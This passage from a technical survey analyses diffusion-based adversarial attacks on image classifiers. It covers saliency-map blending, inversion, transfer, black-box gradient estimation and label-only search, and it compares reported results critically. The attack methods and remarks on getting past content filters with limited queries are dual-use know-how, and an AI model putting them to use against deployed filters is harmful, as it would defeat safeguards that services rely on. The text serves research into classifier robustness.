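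Here $X$ is the picture, $H^k$ the enlarged activation map, $X_b$ a baseline picture such as a black one, and $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication. (The "score" in Score-CAM is the classifier's output for the class, not the score of a diffusion model.) The weight now measures how much of the class score the network recovers when given only that area. This takes one run of the network per activation map, or 2,048 runs for ResNet-50, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

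On 500 ImageNet photographs in which the object filled at most half the frame, 63.7% of the total value of Score-CAM's maps lay inside the annotators' box around the object. The figure was 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 49.3% for Grad-CAM++, a variant that, according to *FD-CAM* (2022), averages only the positive gradients and weights them by higher-order derivatives. In another test, Wang and colleagues blanked out half of each picture according to its map. The class score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM's maps and 47.8% with Grad-CAM's.

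### The blending rule

Both attacks use the same rule to combine the photograph with the generated picture. Let $\tilde x_{t-1}$ be the steered sample, $x^{\text{ref}}$ the reference image and $m$ the saliency map. At every denoising step, the attack adds fresh noise to the reference to bring it to the current noise level, and takes a weighted average:

$$x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,x^{\text{ref}}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon$$

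$$x_{t-1}=m\odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1}+(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}$$

The reference needs added noise because the diffusion model was never trained on images with a clean bus in a noisy scene. The model takes the whole image as input when it removes noise, so it can fit the new surroundings to the bus. Both teams took the rule from RePaint, a 2022 method for inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture). At the last step $\bar\alpha_0=1$, so the reference gets no noise and the finished picture is $m\odot x^{\text{ref}}+(1-m)\odot\tilde x_0$.

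### Adversarial inpainting in AdvDiffuser

Chen and colleagues call their use of this rule adversarial inpainting. They compute a Grad-CAM map once, from the target model and the true class. After the denoising and the PGD attack in each step, the blend restores the reference image where the map is high.

Because the blend comes last, it removes part of the perturbation that PGD added. PGD doesn't take the map into account, so much of the perturbation may fall on pixels that the blend then overwrites. The algorithm also doesn't classify the image again after the final blend, so it could return an image that the classifier once again labels correctly.

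This seems to have happened rarely. Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on three adversarially trained networks, two of them the most robust convolutional networks on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time. The networks still classified between 0.2% and 0.6% of the attacked pictures correctly. With pixel changes of at most 4 on a scale of 255, the best known attacks had left accuracies of 29.2% to 38.1%. The strongest rival in the comparison was GA-PGD, part of the winning entry in a 2021 competition on unrestricted attacks, and it left 1.0% to 5.6%. AdvDiffuser's pictures also stayed closer to the originals. Their SSIM was 0.97 or 0.98, where GA-PGD's was 0.80 at best. (SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and identical pictures score 1.)

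The gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Three robust classifiers were about 10% to 12% accurate under AdvDiffuser and 80% to 83% accurate under GA-PGD. The published table labels these figures success rates, but they only make sense as accuracies, since otherwise an undefended network would have resisted nearly every attack. All of these defences date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current ones would do.

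### The order of steps in ScoreAdv

ScoreAdv keeps the blending rule, replaces Grad-CAM with Score-CAM and replaces PGD with the single gradient shift that it shares with AdvDiff. The order of the steps is less clear. In the algorithm that Huang and Tang published, the blend is on line 9 and the gradient step on line 14. This can't be right as printed, because line 9 needs the steered sample that line 14 computes, and no later line passes the result of line 14 to the next step. Their equations, the caption of their diagram and their prose all put the blend after the gradient step, as in AdvDiffuser. (The listing also recomputes the map at every step. With ResNet-50 and three rounds of 1,000 steps, this would take about six million runs of the network to get the same map each time, so presumably they compute it once.)

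With the blend last, the map also scales the push from the classifier, which becomes

$$(1-m)\odot\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$$

The order of the blend and the push matters little in the areas that the map protects most. If the blend came first, the bus would receive the full push at every step, but where the map is 1, the next blend would overwrite the result. Only the push from the final step would remain, and $\sigma_t^2$ is at most about 0.0001 at that step.

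### From 0 to 1

A map value $m$ of 1 returns the reference pixel exactly, and a value of 0 leaves the sample free. Even a small value can hold the sample close to the reference, because blending happens at every step and each blend multiplies the remaining difference between the two by $1-m$. With $m = 0.05$, only 0.6% of an early difference is left after 100 blends, unless something renews it.

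We can calculate the result in the one-dimensional example, where true-class images follow a standard normal distribution. Suppose the reference is 1, the usual schedule runs for 1,000 steps, and there is no push from the classifier:

| Map value | Average finished image | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | less than 0.01 |
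| 1 | 1 | 0 |

So the map works almost like a switch. At a value of 0.05, the finished image is practically the reference, and adversarial guidance at scale 1 could move it by at most about 0.04, while the decision boundary is one unit away. The same map protects the reference less when a faster sampler takes fewer steps. With 25 steps, a value of 0.05 would leave 28% of an early difference in place. In a real picture, the diffusion model may also rebuild a new object from its surroundings after each blend, which would weaken the pull toward the reference. Even then, a map value of 0.3 doesn't mean that the finished image is a mixture with 30% of the reference.

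Intermediate values have another side effect. The reference and the sample contain independent noise, and averaging makes independent noise partly cancel. If each has noise of variance $1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, the blend has

$$\big(m^2+(1-m)^2\big)\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})$$

When the map is 0.5, the variance is half of what the denoiser was trained on at that time step. The next step then starts from an image with too little noise, so the shortfall grows. In the one-dimensional example, the variance settles at about a third of the training value when the map is 0.5. When the map is 0.05, the variance is about 12% of the training value halfway through the schedule.

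A denoiser set for more noise than the image contains will probably smooth away some real texture. The blend also restores the photograph's texture each time, so the damage may not be visible in the finished picture. Rounding the map to 0 or 1 is an easy way to avoid the problem. Another is to give the reference the same noise as the sample, because averaging two copies of the same noise doesn't reduce it.

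### The classifier's evidence and the object

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM mark the areas the classifier relies on, which may not match the object a person sees. In the test above, even Score-CAM's maps put more than a third of their total value outside the object's box, which itself includes some background. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the network classified a photograph labelled "bicycle" as "person". They computed a map for each label and concluded that the network had linked bicycles with people because most bicycle pictures in its training set include a person.

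If a classifier recognises snow shovels partly by the snow, a saliency map for "shovel" will preserve the snow and may leave part of the handle free to change during the attack. According to *DiG IN* (2024), earlier studies found that methods such as Grad-CAM had mixed success at revealing spurious features like the snow. The map's coarse grid adds to the uncertainty because a thin object can share a cell with a lot of background.

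The map also makes the attack harder because it preserves the areas that lead the target model to predict the true class. The attack has to outweigh that evidence with changes elsewhere, so a more accurate map might lower the success rate.

### ScoreAdv's comparison of maps

Huang and Tang found the opposite. They ran ScoreAdv with three kinds of map:

| Saliency map | Success on ResNet-50 | FID |
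|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.6% | 56.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 93.1% | 54.6 |
| Score-CAM | 97.6% | 44.9 |

If each row is based on 1,000 pictures, as in Huang and Tang's main experiment, the five-point gain in success is too large to be chance. Perhaps Score-CAM's maps fit the objects better, so the attack can change more of the background without spoiling the picture. But the maps may also differ in how much of the picture they cover. Even small map values hold the sample close to the reference, so a modest change in a map's background values could greatly affect the result. Huang and Tang may also have chosen the other settings while using Score-CAM.

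The comparison includes neither a run without a map nor a run with a random map. A run without a map would show whether the map helps at all. The random map could come from a different photograph, so that it has a realistic shape but marks the wrong places. If it worked as well, the benefit would come from copying part of the photograph, regardless of which part. FID alone can't be used to test this, because a map of 1 everywhere would return the original photographs and give an excellent FID.

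Their main comparison gives some reason to doubt that Grad-CAM is the problem. It measures how far the attacked pictures differ from their reference images:

| Attack | SSIM | Typical pixel difference (of 255) | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.654 | 16 | 0.276 | 72.7 |
| DiffAttack | 0.655 | 11 | 0.169 | 48.6 |
| AdvDiffuser | 0.830 | 8 | 0.137 | 45.4 |
| ScoreAdv | 0.832 | 7 | 0.124 | 44.9 |

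LPIPS compares two images by their features inside a neural network, and a lower score means the images are more alike. The pixel differences are converted from PSNR, a logarithmic measure of the average squared error. AdvDiffuser uses Grad-CAM, but its FID is much better than ScoreAdv's with Grad-CAM and almost the same as ScoreAdv's with Score-CAM, so the rest of the method evidently matters a good deal.

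A typical difference of 7 is also surprisingly small for an unrestricted attack. It is about the size of the usual pixel limit of 8, although single pixels can change far more. In one example from Huang and Tang, the largest change was 85. With a reference image, then, ScoreAdv mostly produces a lightly edited photograph rather than a new picture, as we would expect if the map keeps most of the image close to the original.

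The scores cover the whole picture, so they don't show whether the edits fall in the right places. A better test of the map would measure the object and the background separately. It should also use figures from more than one team. Huang and Tang measured an LPIPS of 0.137 for AdvDiffuser, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 0.03 to 0.05, though with different target models.

### Starting from the photograph's own noise

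An attack can also keep the content without a map, by starting from noise that already contains the photograph. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so each of its steps can run approximately in reverse:

$$x_{t+1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat x_0(x_t)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

This is called inversion. It turns the photograph into a noisy image from which ordinary DDIM steps regenerate nearly the same photograph. The attack then changes the noisy image a little so that the regenerated picture fools the classifier. (The reversal is only approximate because it uses the noise prediction for $x_t$ where it should use the one for $x_{t+1}$.)

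DiffAttack, the method in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), inverts the photograph only partway. The early denoising steps settle most of the layout, so a partial inversion largely preserves it. But stopping too soon leaves the image so close to the photograph that the attack can change little, while inverting far enough for the attack to work starts to alter the structure.

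DiffAttack limits this drift with the diffusion model's self-attention maps, which record how strongly each location in the image draws on every other location. These maps capture the arrangement of a picture while largely ignoring its colours and textures. The attack keeps an unaltered copy of the inverted image, which reproduces the original photograph well, and keeps the altered image's self-attention maps close to the copy's. It could therefore change a bus's paint but not its outline. The constraint applies equally to the bus and the road, and DiffAttack's low SSIM in the table above suggests that fine structure changes across the picture. Some of that change may come from Stable Diffusion's encoder and decoder, which alter a picture slightly even without an attack.

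*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), which also inverts the photograph first. It then searches nearby latent images for one that regenerates as an adversarial picture. Because the search takes place in the latent space, the diffusion model determines what the changes look like.

A simpler method is to add random noise to the photograph up to some time step and denoise from there. In the one-dimensional example, the average finished image is $\bar\alpha_t$ times the reference. Starting from step 100 of 1,000 keeps about 90% of the reference, while starting from step 500 keeps only 8%. Real photographs keep more of their content because neighbouring pixels are alike, so a large shape remains recognisable in noise that hides individual pixels.

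A defender who uses noise to clean an attacked picture faces the same choice. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) explains that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much distorts the content, so it uses an attention mask to vary the amount of noise from one area to another. An attacker could similarly use a saliency map to add little noise to the bus and more to the background.

### Restoring the object against inverting the picture

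*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison of blending and inversion, although the study had a somewhat different aim. The researchers wanted to keep a particular object, such as someone's teapot or dog, intact during strong targeted attacks on ResNet-50. They placed a second, less prominent object, which they call the carrier, in the background to absorb some of the changes. They tested 20 objects with 30 adversarial classes each. To measure how well the object survived, they compared its features from a separate network, DINOv3, before and after the attack. A similarity of 1 means no change.

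One version of their attack paints in a new background while the classifier steers it, and restores the object by blending after every step. The mask comes from a segmentation model that traces the outline of the object, so it doesn't depend on what the classifier uses. The other two versions finish the picture first, invert it part of the way and then steer its reconstruction, with no blending:

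| Attack | Similarity of the object | Targeted success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Blending after each step | 0.996 | 28% to 74% |
| Inversion, two versions | 0.980 to 0.986 | 95% to 99.7% |

Blending preserved the object almost perfectly but made the attack succeed much less often. This fits the argument that protecting the object hinders the attack, although the comparison isn't clean, because the blending version has to build the background while fooling the classifier. The result also makes it harder to explain ScoreAdv's 97.6% by good object protection alone. A saliency map with gaps would let the attack change more of the object.

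The carrier protects the object in a less direct way. Jiang and colleagues scale the classifier's gradient to a fixed overall size before each push, so a larger gradient in one area leaves less for the others. If $g_S$, $g_C$ and $g_R$ are the parts of the gradient on the object, the carrier and everything else, the push on the object is proportional to

$$\frac{\|g_S\|}{\sqrt{\|g_S\|^2+\|g_C\|^2+\|g_R\|^2}}$$

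If the carrier's part is as large as the other two combined, and those two stay the same, the push on the object falls by 29%. In a test with stronger guidance, every version succeeded on all pictures. Similarity was 0.793 without a carrier, and 0.935 and 0.981 for the two inversion versions that used a carrier.

The carriers in that last test were objects of the adversarial class. If a picture shows a teapot with a small school bus behind it, a classifier that labels it "school bus" is not clearly wrong.

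## Steering without the target model's gradients

Companies that run image classifiers usually keep the weights private, so an attacker can't compute the gradients that adversarial guidance needs. Some services return a probability for every class, while others return only a label. An attacker may also be unable to test images before the attack. Diffusion attacks exist for each of these situations.

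### Transfer from a surrogate model

An attacker who can't observe the target at all has to rely on transfer. Collins and colleagues compared how well several attacks transfer, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their averages cover nine classifiers, including ResNet-50, so the last column below excludes the surrogate.

| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Average, all nine | Average, other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
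| PGD | 99.4% | 17.6% | 7.3% |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| ACA | 78.8% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| Plain guidance, targeted | 99.6% | 39.0% | 31.4% |
| Plain guidance, untargeted | 99.9% | 45.7% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, targeted | 96.9% | 56.8% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 68.2% | 64.3% |

The other eight classifiers already get 5.7% of the clean photographs wrong, so PGD hardly transfers. Untargeted NatADiff transfers best, but the targeted version is only about two points ahead of ACA, so most of the untargeted version's lead comes from choosing an adversarial class that resembles the true one. NatADiff also generates its images from scratch, and classifiers get some generated images wrong even without steering, whereas ACA starts from photographs that they mostly get right.

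The success rate also depends on which model is attacked. Untargeted NatADiff images made with ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, 72.1% of the time, but fooled ViT-H, a large vision Transformer, 45.3% of the time.

Yuhang Chen and colleagues (not the teams behind AdvDiffuser and ACA) repeated the comparison in 2026 with nine surrogates and eleven targets, and averaged the results. The targets correctly classified 34.3% of NatADiff's pictures, 38.6% of ACA's and 39.4% of DiffAttack's, a smaller lead for NatADiff than in its developers' own test. The strongest transfer attack was APA-GC, a version of a 2025 method that adds up gradients over the denoising steps. It cut accuracy to 17.7%, but its FID of 72.0 was the worst of the unrestricted attacks.

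Huang and Tang compared ScoreAdv with AdvDiff on ten classifiers, using four of them as surrogates. These averages leave out the surrogate:

| Surrogate | AdvDiff | ScoreAdv |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.7% | 51.2% |
| VGG19 | 43.7% | 50.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 44.4% | 49.8% |
| ViT-B | 50.3% | 57.3% |

The difference with ResNet-50 is small enough that it could be due to chance, since each average counts the same pictures nine times. The larger differences come largely from two MLP-Mixers, networks that use neither convolution nor attention. With VGG19 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv fooled the smaller Mixer 85.7% of the time, while AdvDiff fooled it 60.3% of the time. Without the two Mixers, ScoreAdv's lead falls from 7.2 points to 2.7.

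AdvDiff's transfer rates depend heavily on the test. AdvDiff's developers reported that 20.5% of the targeted images made with ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152. In Huang and Tang's test, 44.5% of AdvDiff's images fooled WideResNet-50, another close relative of ResNet-50.

### Why visible cues might transfer better

Collins and colleagues argue that NatADiff's images transfer between networks because different networks share the same shortcut cues. A hidden perturbation instead exploits the exact weights of one network.

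The one-dimensional example makes the difference concrete. Let $x$ again be the visible feature and $h$ the strength of a hidden pattern, to which the surrogate responds strongly. Now add a second classifier with the same boundary in $x$ that responds to the pattern only a tenth as much:

$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x-2)-80h}},\qquad p_2=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4(x-2)-8h}}$$

Both classifiers give the adversarial class a probability of 98% for an image at $x=3$ without the pattern. For an image at $x=0$ with $h=0.15$, the surrogate also gives 98%, but the second classifier gives only 0.1%. An attacker who looks only at the surrogate can't tell the two images apart.

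Some networks' responses overlap more than others'. Images that AutoAttack altered to fool ResNet-50 raised ResNet-152's error rate from 2.9% to 10.0% but left ViT-H's practically unchanged. So similar networks seem to share some of the hidden patterns too.

Pixel perturbations can also transfer much better when an attack is designed for transfer. S²I-FGSM, which randomly alters the picture's frequency content while computing gradients, cut accuracy to 41.9% in Chen and colleagues' test, not far behind ACA. Its pictures had an FID of 77.2, compared with 57.8 for the clean photographs. ScoreAdv also fits the explanation poorly. It doesn't deliberately add features of the adversarial class, and with a reference image it mostly makes light edits, yet about half of its pictures transfer.

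Distortion may also explain some of the transfer. When Collins and colleagues used ViT-H as the surrogate and chose adversarial classes at random, the images fooled the other eight classifiers 70.0% of the time. This was the highest rate in their main comparison, but the images also had the worst FID, at 88.0. Collins and colleagues attribute the high success rate partly to visible artefacts.

The other classifiers' labels could help separate these explanations. If a snowbank is a shared cue for snowplows, other networks should also tend to label the picture "snowplow", whereas a distorted picture should produce a wider mix of wrong labels. The transfer rates above count any wrong label, so they can't show this difference. People would also need to confirm that the picture still shows a bus, because every network would label it "snowplow" if it had turned into one.

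### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate its gradient by changing the image slightly and watching the probability of a wrong class. Chen and colleagues do this between denoising steps. Their best search method, ZOsignSGD, tries $q$ random directions $u_k$ and computes

$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{k=1}^{q}\frac{S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)}{\eta}\,u_k,\qquad S(x)=\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$$

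where $\eta$ is a small step size. Each fraction measures how steeply the log-probability rises in one direction. Directions that raise it get a positive weight and directions that lower it a negative one, so over many random directions the sum approaches the true gradient. The attack then moves every number in the image a fixed distance according to the sign of $\hat g$. For the adversarial class $y_a$ it always uses the most probable wrong class at that moment.

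The estimate is rough because a few dozen directions cover little of a space with thousands of dimensions. With $q$ directions in $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{q/d}$ when $q$ is much smaller than $d$. A 224×224 color image has 150,528 values, while Stable Diffusion's compressed version, the latent, has 3,136. With 30 directions, the cosine is about 0.014 for the pixels and 0.1 for the latent. This is a good reason to search in the latent space, although the estimated direction is mostly noise even there.

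The full attack works as follows:

1. Invert the photograph over the last 5 of 20 DDIM steps.
2. Search near the resulting noisy image for a change that makes a wrong class more probable, moving no number by more than 0.1. Stop early if the target gets the decoded image wrong.
3. Take one denoising step toward the original content, search again from the new image, and repeat until the picture is finished.

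This gives six searches of up to 60 or 120 queries each, so a picture needs at most 360 or 720 queries. By the last five steps, the image contains little enough noise that Chen and colleagues can decode it and send it directly to the target without estimating the clean image.

They also tried spending all the queries on the inverted image and running the remaining denoising steps before each query. This version reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 34.5% after 360 queries, compared with 21.8% for the original attack, which searches between steps. However, the original could change the image six times and the alternative only once. With a larger limit of 0.15, the alternative reduced accuracy to 20.9% with a slightly better FID than the original. The main benefit of searching between steps is therefore speed, as it ran four to ten times faster.

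### Results on eleven classifiers

Chen and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven target models: five convolutional networks, four vision Transformers and two MLP-Mixers. With up to 720 queries per photograph, ZOsignSGD cut the targets' average accuracy to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. APA-GC, the best transfer attack, cut it to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0.

The advantage in accuracy depends on the number of queries. With 360 queries, the same search left accuracy at 21.3%, a worse result than APA-GC's. The transfer attacks also sent no queries, and averaging over nine surrogates includes poor ones that an attacker with some access to the target could rule out. The gap in FID is more robust because it hardly changes with the number of queries.

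The search method mattered a lot. With 720 queries, three methods that change every number in the compressed image at once left the classifier with between 12.1% and 14.3% accuracy. SimBA, which changes one number at a time and so can test only a fraction of the 3,136 numbers within that budget, left it with 70.8%.

High success against one target doesn't make these pictures natural adversarial images. The search fits each picture to a single classifier, and the visible changes are mostly to fine textures, such as those of a license plate or the ground. The search could easily be finding weaknesses that other classifiers don't share.

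### Guidance toward the runner-up class

The diffusion model pulls the image back toward the original content at each denoising step, which can undo the search's progress. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional mixture of three Gaussians and only eight queries per step. The search alone fooled the target in 10% of runs. They then changed the denoising steps to help the attack.

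One way is to add guidance toward the target's current runner-up class, the wrong class with the highest probability. They call this adaptive-target guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)]+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y_a)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)]$$

The middle term steers toward the true class $y$, with $w=2.5$, and the last term steers toward the runner-up $y_a$. Finding the runner-up takes one extra query per step, and the diffusion model supplies the direction. Boundary guidance is similar, but it fixes the adversarial class in advance and uses a prompt that names both classes. In the two-dimensional example, runner-up guidance raised the success rate from 10% to 100%.

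On real photographs, the effect was smaller but consistent. Across the six search methods and both budgets, accuracy fell by 4.1 to 8.0 points and FID rose by 2.1 to 4.5 at $s=1.5$. At $s=2.5$, accuracy fell by 5.6 to 15.3 points and FID rose by 5.4 to 9.3.

Runner-up guidance seems to rarely turn a picture into the runner-up class, at least at $s=1.5$, where ResNet-50 still correctly classified 85.2% of the pictures made without any search. Five late steps are probably too few to redraw an object. Some pictures might still turn into the runner-up at $s=2.5$, where the two classes have equal weight.

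### Searching near the original prompt

The other variant, target-search guidance, keeps the name of the true class but slightly changes the prompt's embedding. At each step, the attack tries 60 random changes to the embedding and queries the target model with the clean-image estimate that each one produces. It then estimates a gradient as before and moves the embedding a small step along the gradient's sign. SD-NAE also changes the embedding, but it needs the classifier's gradients to do so.

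With 60 queries per latent search, this lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7. Chen and colleagues consider it the best balance between success and image quality among their variants. For ZOsignSGD, though, the extra queries do more good elsewhere:

| ZOsignSGD with | Most queries per picture | Average accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
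| runner-up guidance, $s=1.5$ | 365 | 14.6% | 62.8 |
| embedding search | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| no guidance | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| runner-up guidance, $s=2.5$ | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

The plain search with 720 queries leaves the target model with lower accuracy than the embedding search with 665, and its images have a lower (better) FID. The embedding search works better with weaker search methods. With SimBA, it left 55.0% accuracy, while the plain search with a similar total number of queries left 70.8%. Runner-up guidance is the better choice when few queries are available and some loss of quality is acceptable.

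### Attacks that see only the label

A content filter may reveal only whether it has accepted a picture. Small changes then usually produce no response at all, so there is no slope to measure. Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, propose a 2026 method for this case, AdvDiffEdit, which works by trial and error:

1. Add noise to the photograph, starting at 30% of the noise schedule. Try up to 50 random noise patterns, compute the clean-image estimate for each, and keep the first one that the target gets wrong. If none works, lower the prompt's guidance scale and try again with more noise.
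2. Make small random changes to that noise pattern. Accept a change only if the target still gets the estimate wrong and the estimate moves closer to the photograph.
3. Denoise the image fully and ask the target again. If it now answers correctly, start another pass from the new picture with less noise.

More noise makes an error easier to find but keeps less of the photograph. It also leaves more denoising steps, so an error in the estimate is less likely to survive in the finished picture. When an error has disappeared, Wang and Cullina therefore start each new pass with less noise.

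The paper describes its default settings as favouring quality, but nearly all of the attack's success comes from high noise levels. Without refinement, the attack succeeded 5.6% of the time with noise capped at 30% of the schedule, 35.5% at 40%, 75.4% at 50% and 97.3% at 60%.

Some of this success comes from the number of tries. If the target misclassifies 5% of randomly redrawn versions of a photograph, the chance of finding at least one error in 50 independent tries is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. This is acceptable if the aim is to find errors that resemble natural ones, because the attack selects mistakes from the diffusion model's ordinary output, and a yes-or-no answer gives it little information for building a pattern tailored to one network.

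Pictures that AdvDiffEdit made by querying ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average. The rate was 7.1% for HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), which searches the pixels using only labels. DiffAttack and ACA, which use ResNet-50's gradients, reached 61.7% and 55.4%. But AdvDiffEdit's pictures had a worse FID than DiffAttack's or ACA's, so visible distortion may account for part of the transfer.

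Chen and colleagues adapted HSJA to their own setup and found, unexpectedly, that more queries weakened the attack. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 37.9% with 360 queries to 45.2% with 7,200. HSJA keeps moving the image toward the original until it sits on the decision boundary, and saving it in 8-bit format can then push it back to the correctly classified side.

### Comparing the three kinds of access

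Running times and FID scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, but all three teams also tested DiffAttack, so the brackets below give its result from the same paper.

| Attack | What it observes | Queries | Seconds per picture | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance, targeted | nothing | 0 | 13.5 (14.2) | 48.9 (64.1) |
| NatADiff, targeted | nothing | 0 | 103.1 (14.2) | 66.5 (64.1) |
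| ZOsignSGD between steps | probabilities | up to 720 | 12.2 (18.3) | 59.6 (65.4) |
| AdvDiffEdit | label | about 1,000 | 24.1 (32.2) | 68.2 (62.2) |

Plain guidance and NatADiff generate new pictures, so their FID partly reflects Stable Diffusion's general image quality. Among the attacks that edit a photograph, access to probabilities seems to improve quality. Chen and colleagues' search has a better FID than DiffAttack, whereas AdvDiffEdit's is worse. NatADiff takes more than seven times as long as plain guidance, mainly because it repeats denoising steps and computes gradients over much more of the run.

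Computing time is unlikely to stop an attacker, but needing hundreds of queries might, because a service can limit or charge for queries and may notice a long series of nearly identical pictures. Wang and Cullina argue that label-only access is more realistic because many deployed systems reveal only a decision. This is a fair objection to attacks that need probabilities, though their own method still needs about 1,000 queries per picture.

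Transfer avoids this drawback, but the conditions in the tests above favor it. The surrogates and targets all sort pictures into the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and most were trained on the same photographs. A private classifier with other classes and other training data may share fewer cues with any surrogate an attacker can obtain.

An attacker could also combine transfer with a few label queries. If any picture of a school bus will do, the attacker can generate several using a surrogate and submit them one at a time until one works. With targeted NatADiff's 51.8% success rate, this would take about two submissions on average if successes are independent. The long searches are mainly useful to someone who has to alter one particular photograph.

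## The trade-off between attack success and image fidelity

An attacker who has the target model's gradients can bring the success rate close to 100% by raising the guidance scale, but this makes the images worse. Some of the loss in quality is unavoidable. The classifier gets only a few of a diffusion model's ordinary school buses wrong, so a higher success rate requires a different mix of images. The rest of the loss comes from guidance that is stronger than necessary or that changes the image in ways that do little to fool the classifier. Several methods try to reduce this part of the loss.

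### The least that success can cost

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. If $p$ is the distribution of the diffusion model's ordinary pictures and $q$ that of the steered ones, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\int q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

It is zero when $q$ and $p$ are identical, and it grows as $q$ concentrates on pictures that are rare under $p$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

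In the one-dimensional example, 2.3% of true-class images already lie past the decision boundary at 2. Dai and colleagues describe the ideal attack as sampling only these errors. The steered distribution is then 44 times as dense as the ordinary one beyond the boundary and zero elsewhere, so the divergence is $\log 44$, or 3.78 nats. An attacker could get the same result by generating ordinary images and discarding those the classifier gets right, which would take about 44 images per error.

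A 50% success rate requires a divergence of at least 1.21 nats from the original image distribution. The attacker reaches this minimum by drawing half the images from the natural errors and half from the correctly classified images, leaving the distribution within each group unchanged. Shifting the whole distribution by 2 also gives 50% success, but the divergence is 2.0 nats because the shift moves every image.

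The same reasoning gives a bound for any attack. Let $b$ be the base error rate, meaning the share of ordinary pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and $a$ the success rate after steering. Write $p_E$ and $q_E$ for the two distributions within the error region, and $p_C$ and $q_C$ for those among correctly classified pictures. Inside the error region, $q/p$ equals $(a/b)(q_E/p_E)$, and a similar formula holds outside it. Substituting both into the integral gives

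$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}+a\,\mathrm{KL}(q_E\|p_E)+(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(q_C\|p_C)$$

The last two terms are never negative, and they are zero if steering changes only how many images fall on each side of the boundary. The first two terms therefore give the minimum loss of fidelity, and any loss from the last two is avoidable.

The minimum depends heavily on the base error rate. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) generated pictures with Stable Diffusion without steering. ResNet-50 classified only 40% of them correctly when the prompts covered all 1,000 ImageNet class names. *VENOM* then removed names that gave misclassified pictures, such as "drake" and "black widow", and ResNet-50 classified 72% correctly for the 466 names that remained.

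| Base error rate | Cost of 50% success | Cost of 95% | Cost of 100% | Ordinary pictures per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (one-dimensional example) | 1.21 | 3.40 | 3.78 | 44 |
| 5.3% (ResNet-50 on clean photographs) | 0.80 | 2.59 | 2.94 | 19 |
| 28% (Stable Diffusion, filtered names) | 0.11 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 3.6 |

If any wrong label will do, an attacker using Stable Diffusion needs fewer than four ordinary images per ResNet-50 error. However, some of these errors would be due to badly generated images rather than the classifier.

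Targeting a randomly chosen adversarial class requires a much larger shift from the original image distribution. The 28% error rate is spread over 999 wrong classes, an average of about 0.028% each. At that rate, full success requires a divergence of at least 8.2 nats, and the average over classes is higher still if some are much rarer errors than others. This helps explain why NatADiff's images have a better FID when the adversarial class resembles the true one.

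The bound applies to the whole set of pictures. An attack that sampled only natural errors would produce perfectly realistic pictures and lose only variety. That loss would still raise FID. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of real photographs, yet its FID to the validation set is about 50.

### Where a larger guidance scale overshoots

Adversarial guidance doesn't reach the minimum even if it works exactly as its derivation intends. At scale $s$, the finished pictures in the one-dimensional example should follow the density $e^{-x^2/2}\,p_f(y_a\mid x)^s$. We can calculate what that costs:

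| Guidance scale | Success rate | Cost in nats | Minimum for that success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.24 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 90% | 3.59 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 4.59 | 3.78 |

At scale 1, guidance reduces fidelity even more than shifting the whole distribution does, because it also crowds the images around the boundary. At scale 10, nearly every image is an error, but the images lie further out than necessary. Their average is 2.81, compared with 2.37 for the natural errors.

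### Success and FID in NatADiff's sweep

Collins and colleagues ran targeted NatADiff at four guidance scales on three classifiers, with 50 pictures per setting. With so few pictures, the FID values can only usefully be compared with each other. Each pair below gives the success rate on the classifier that supplied the gradients, then the FID to ImageNet's validation photographs.

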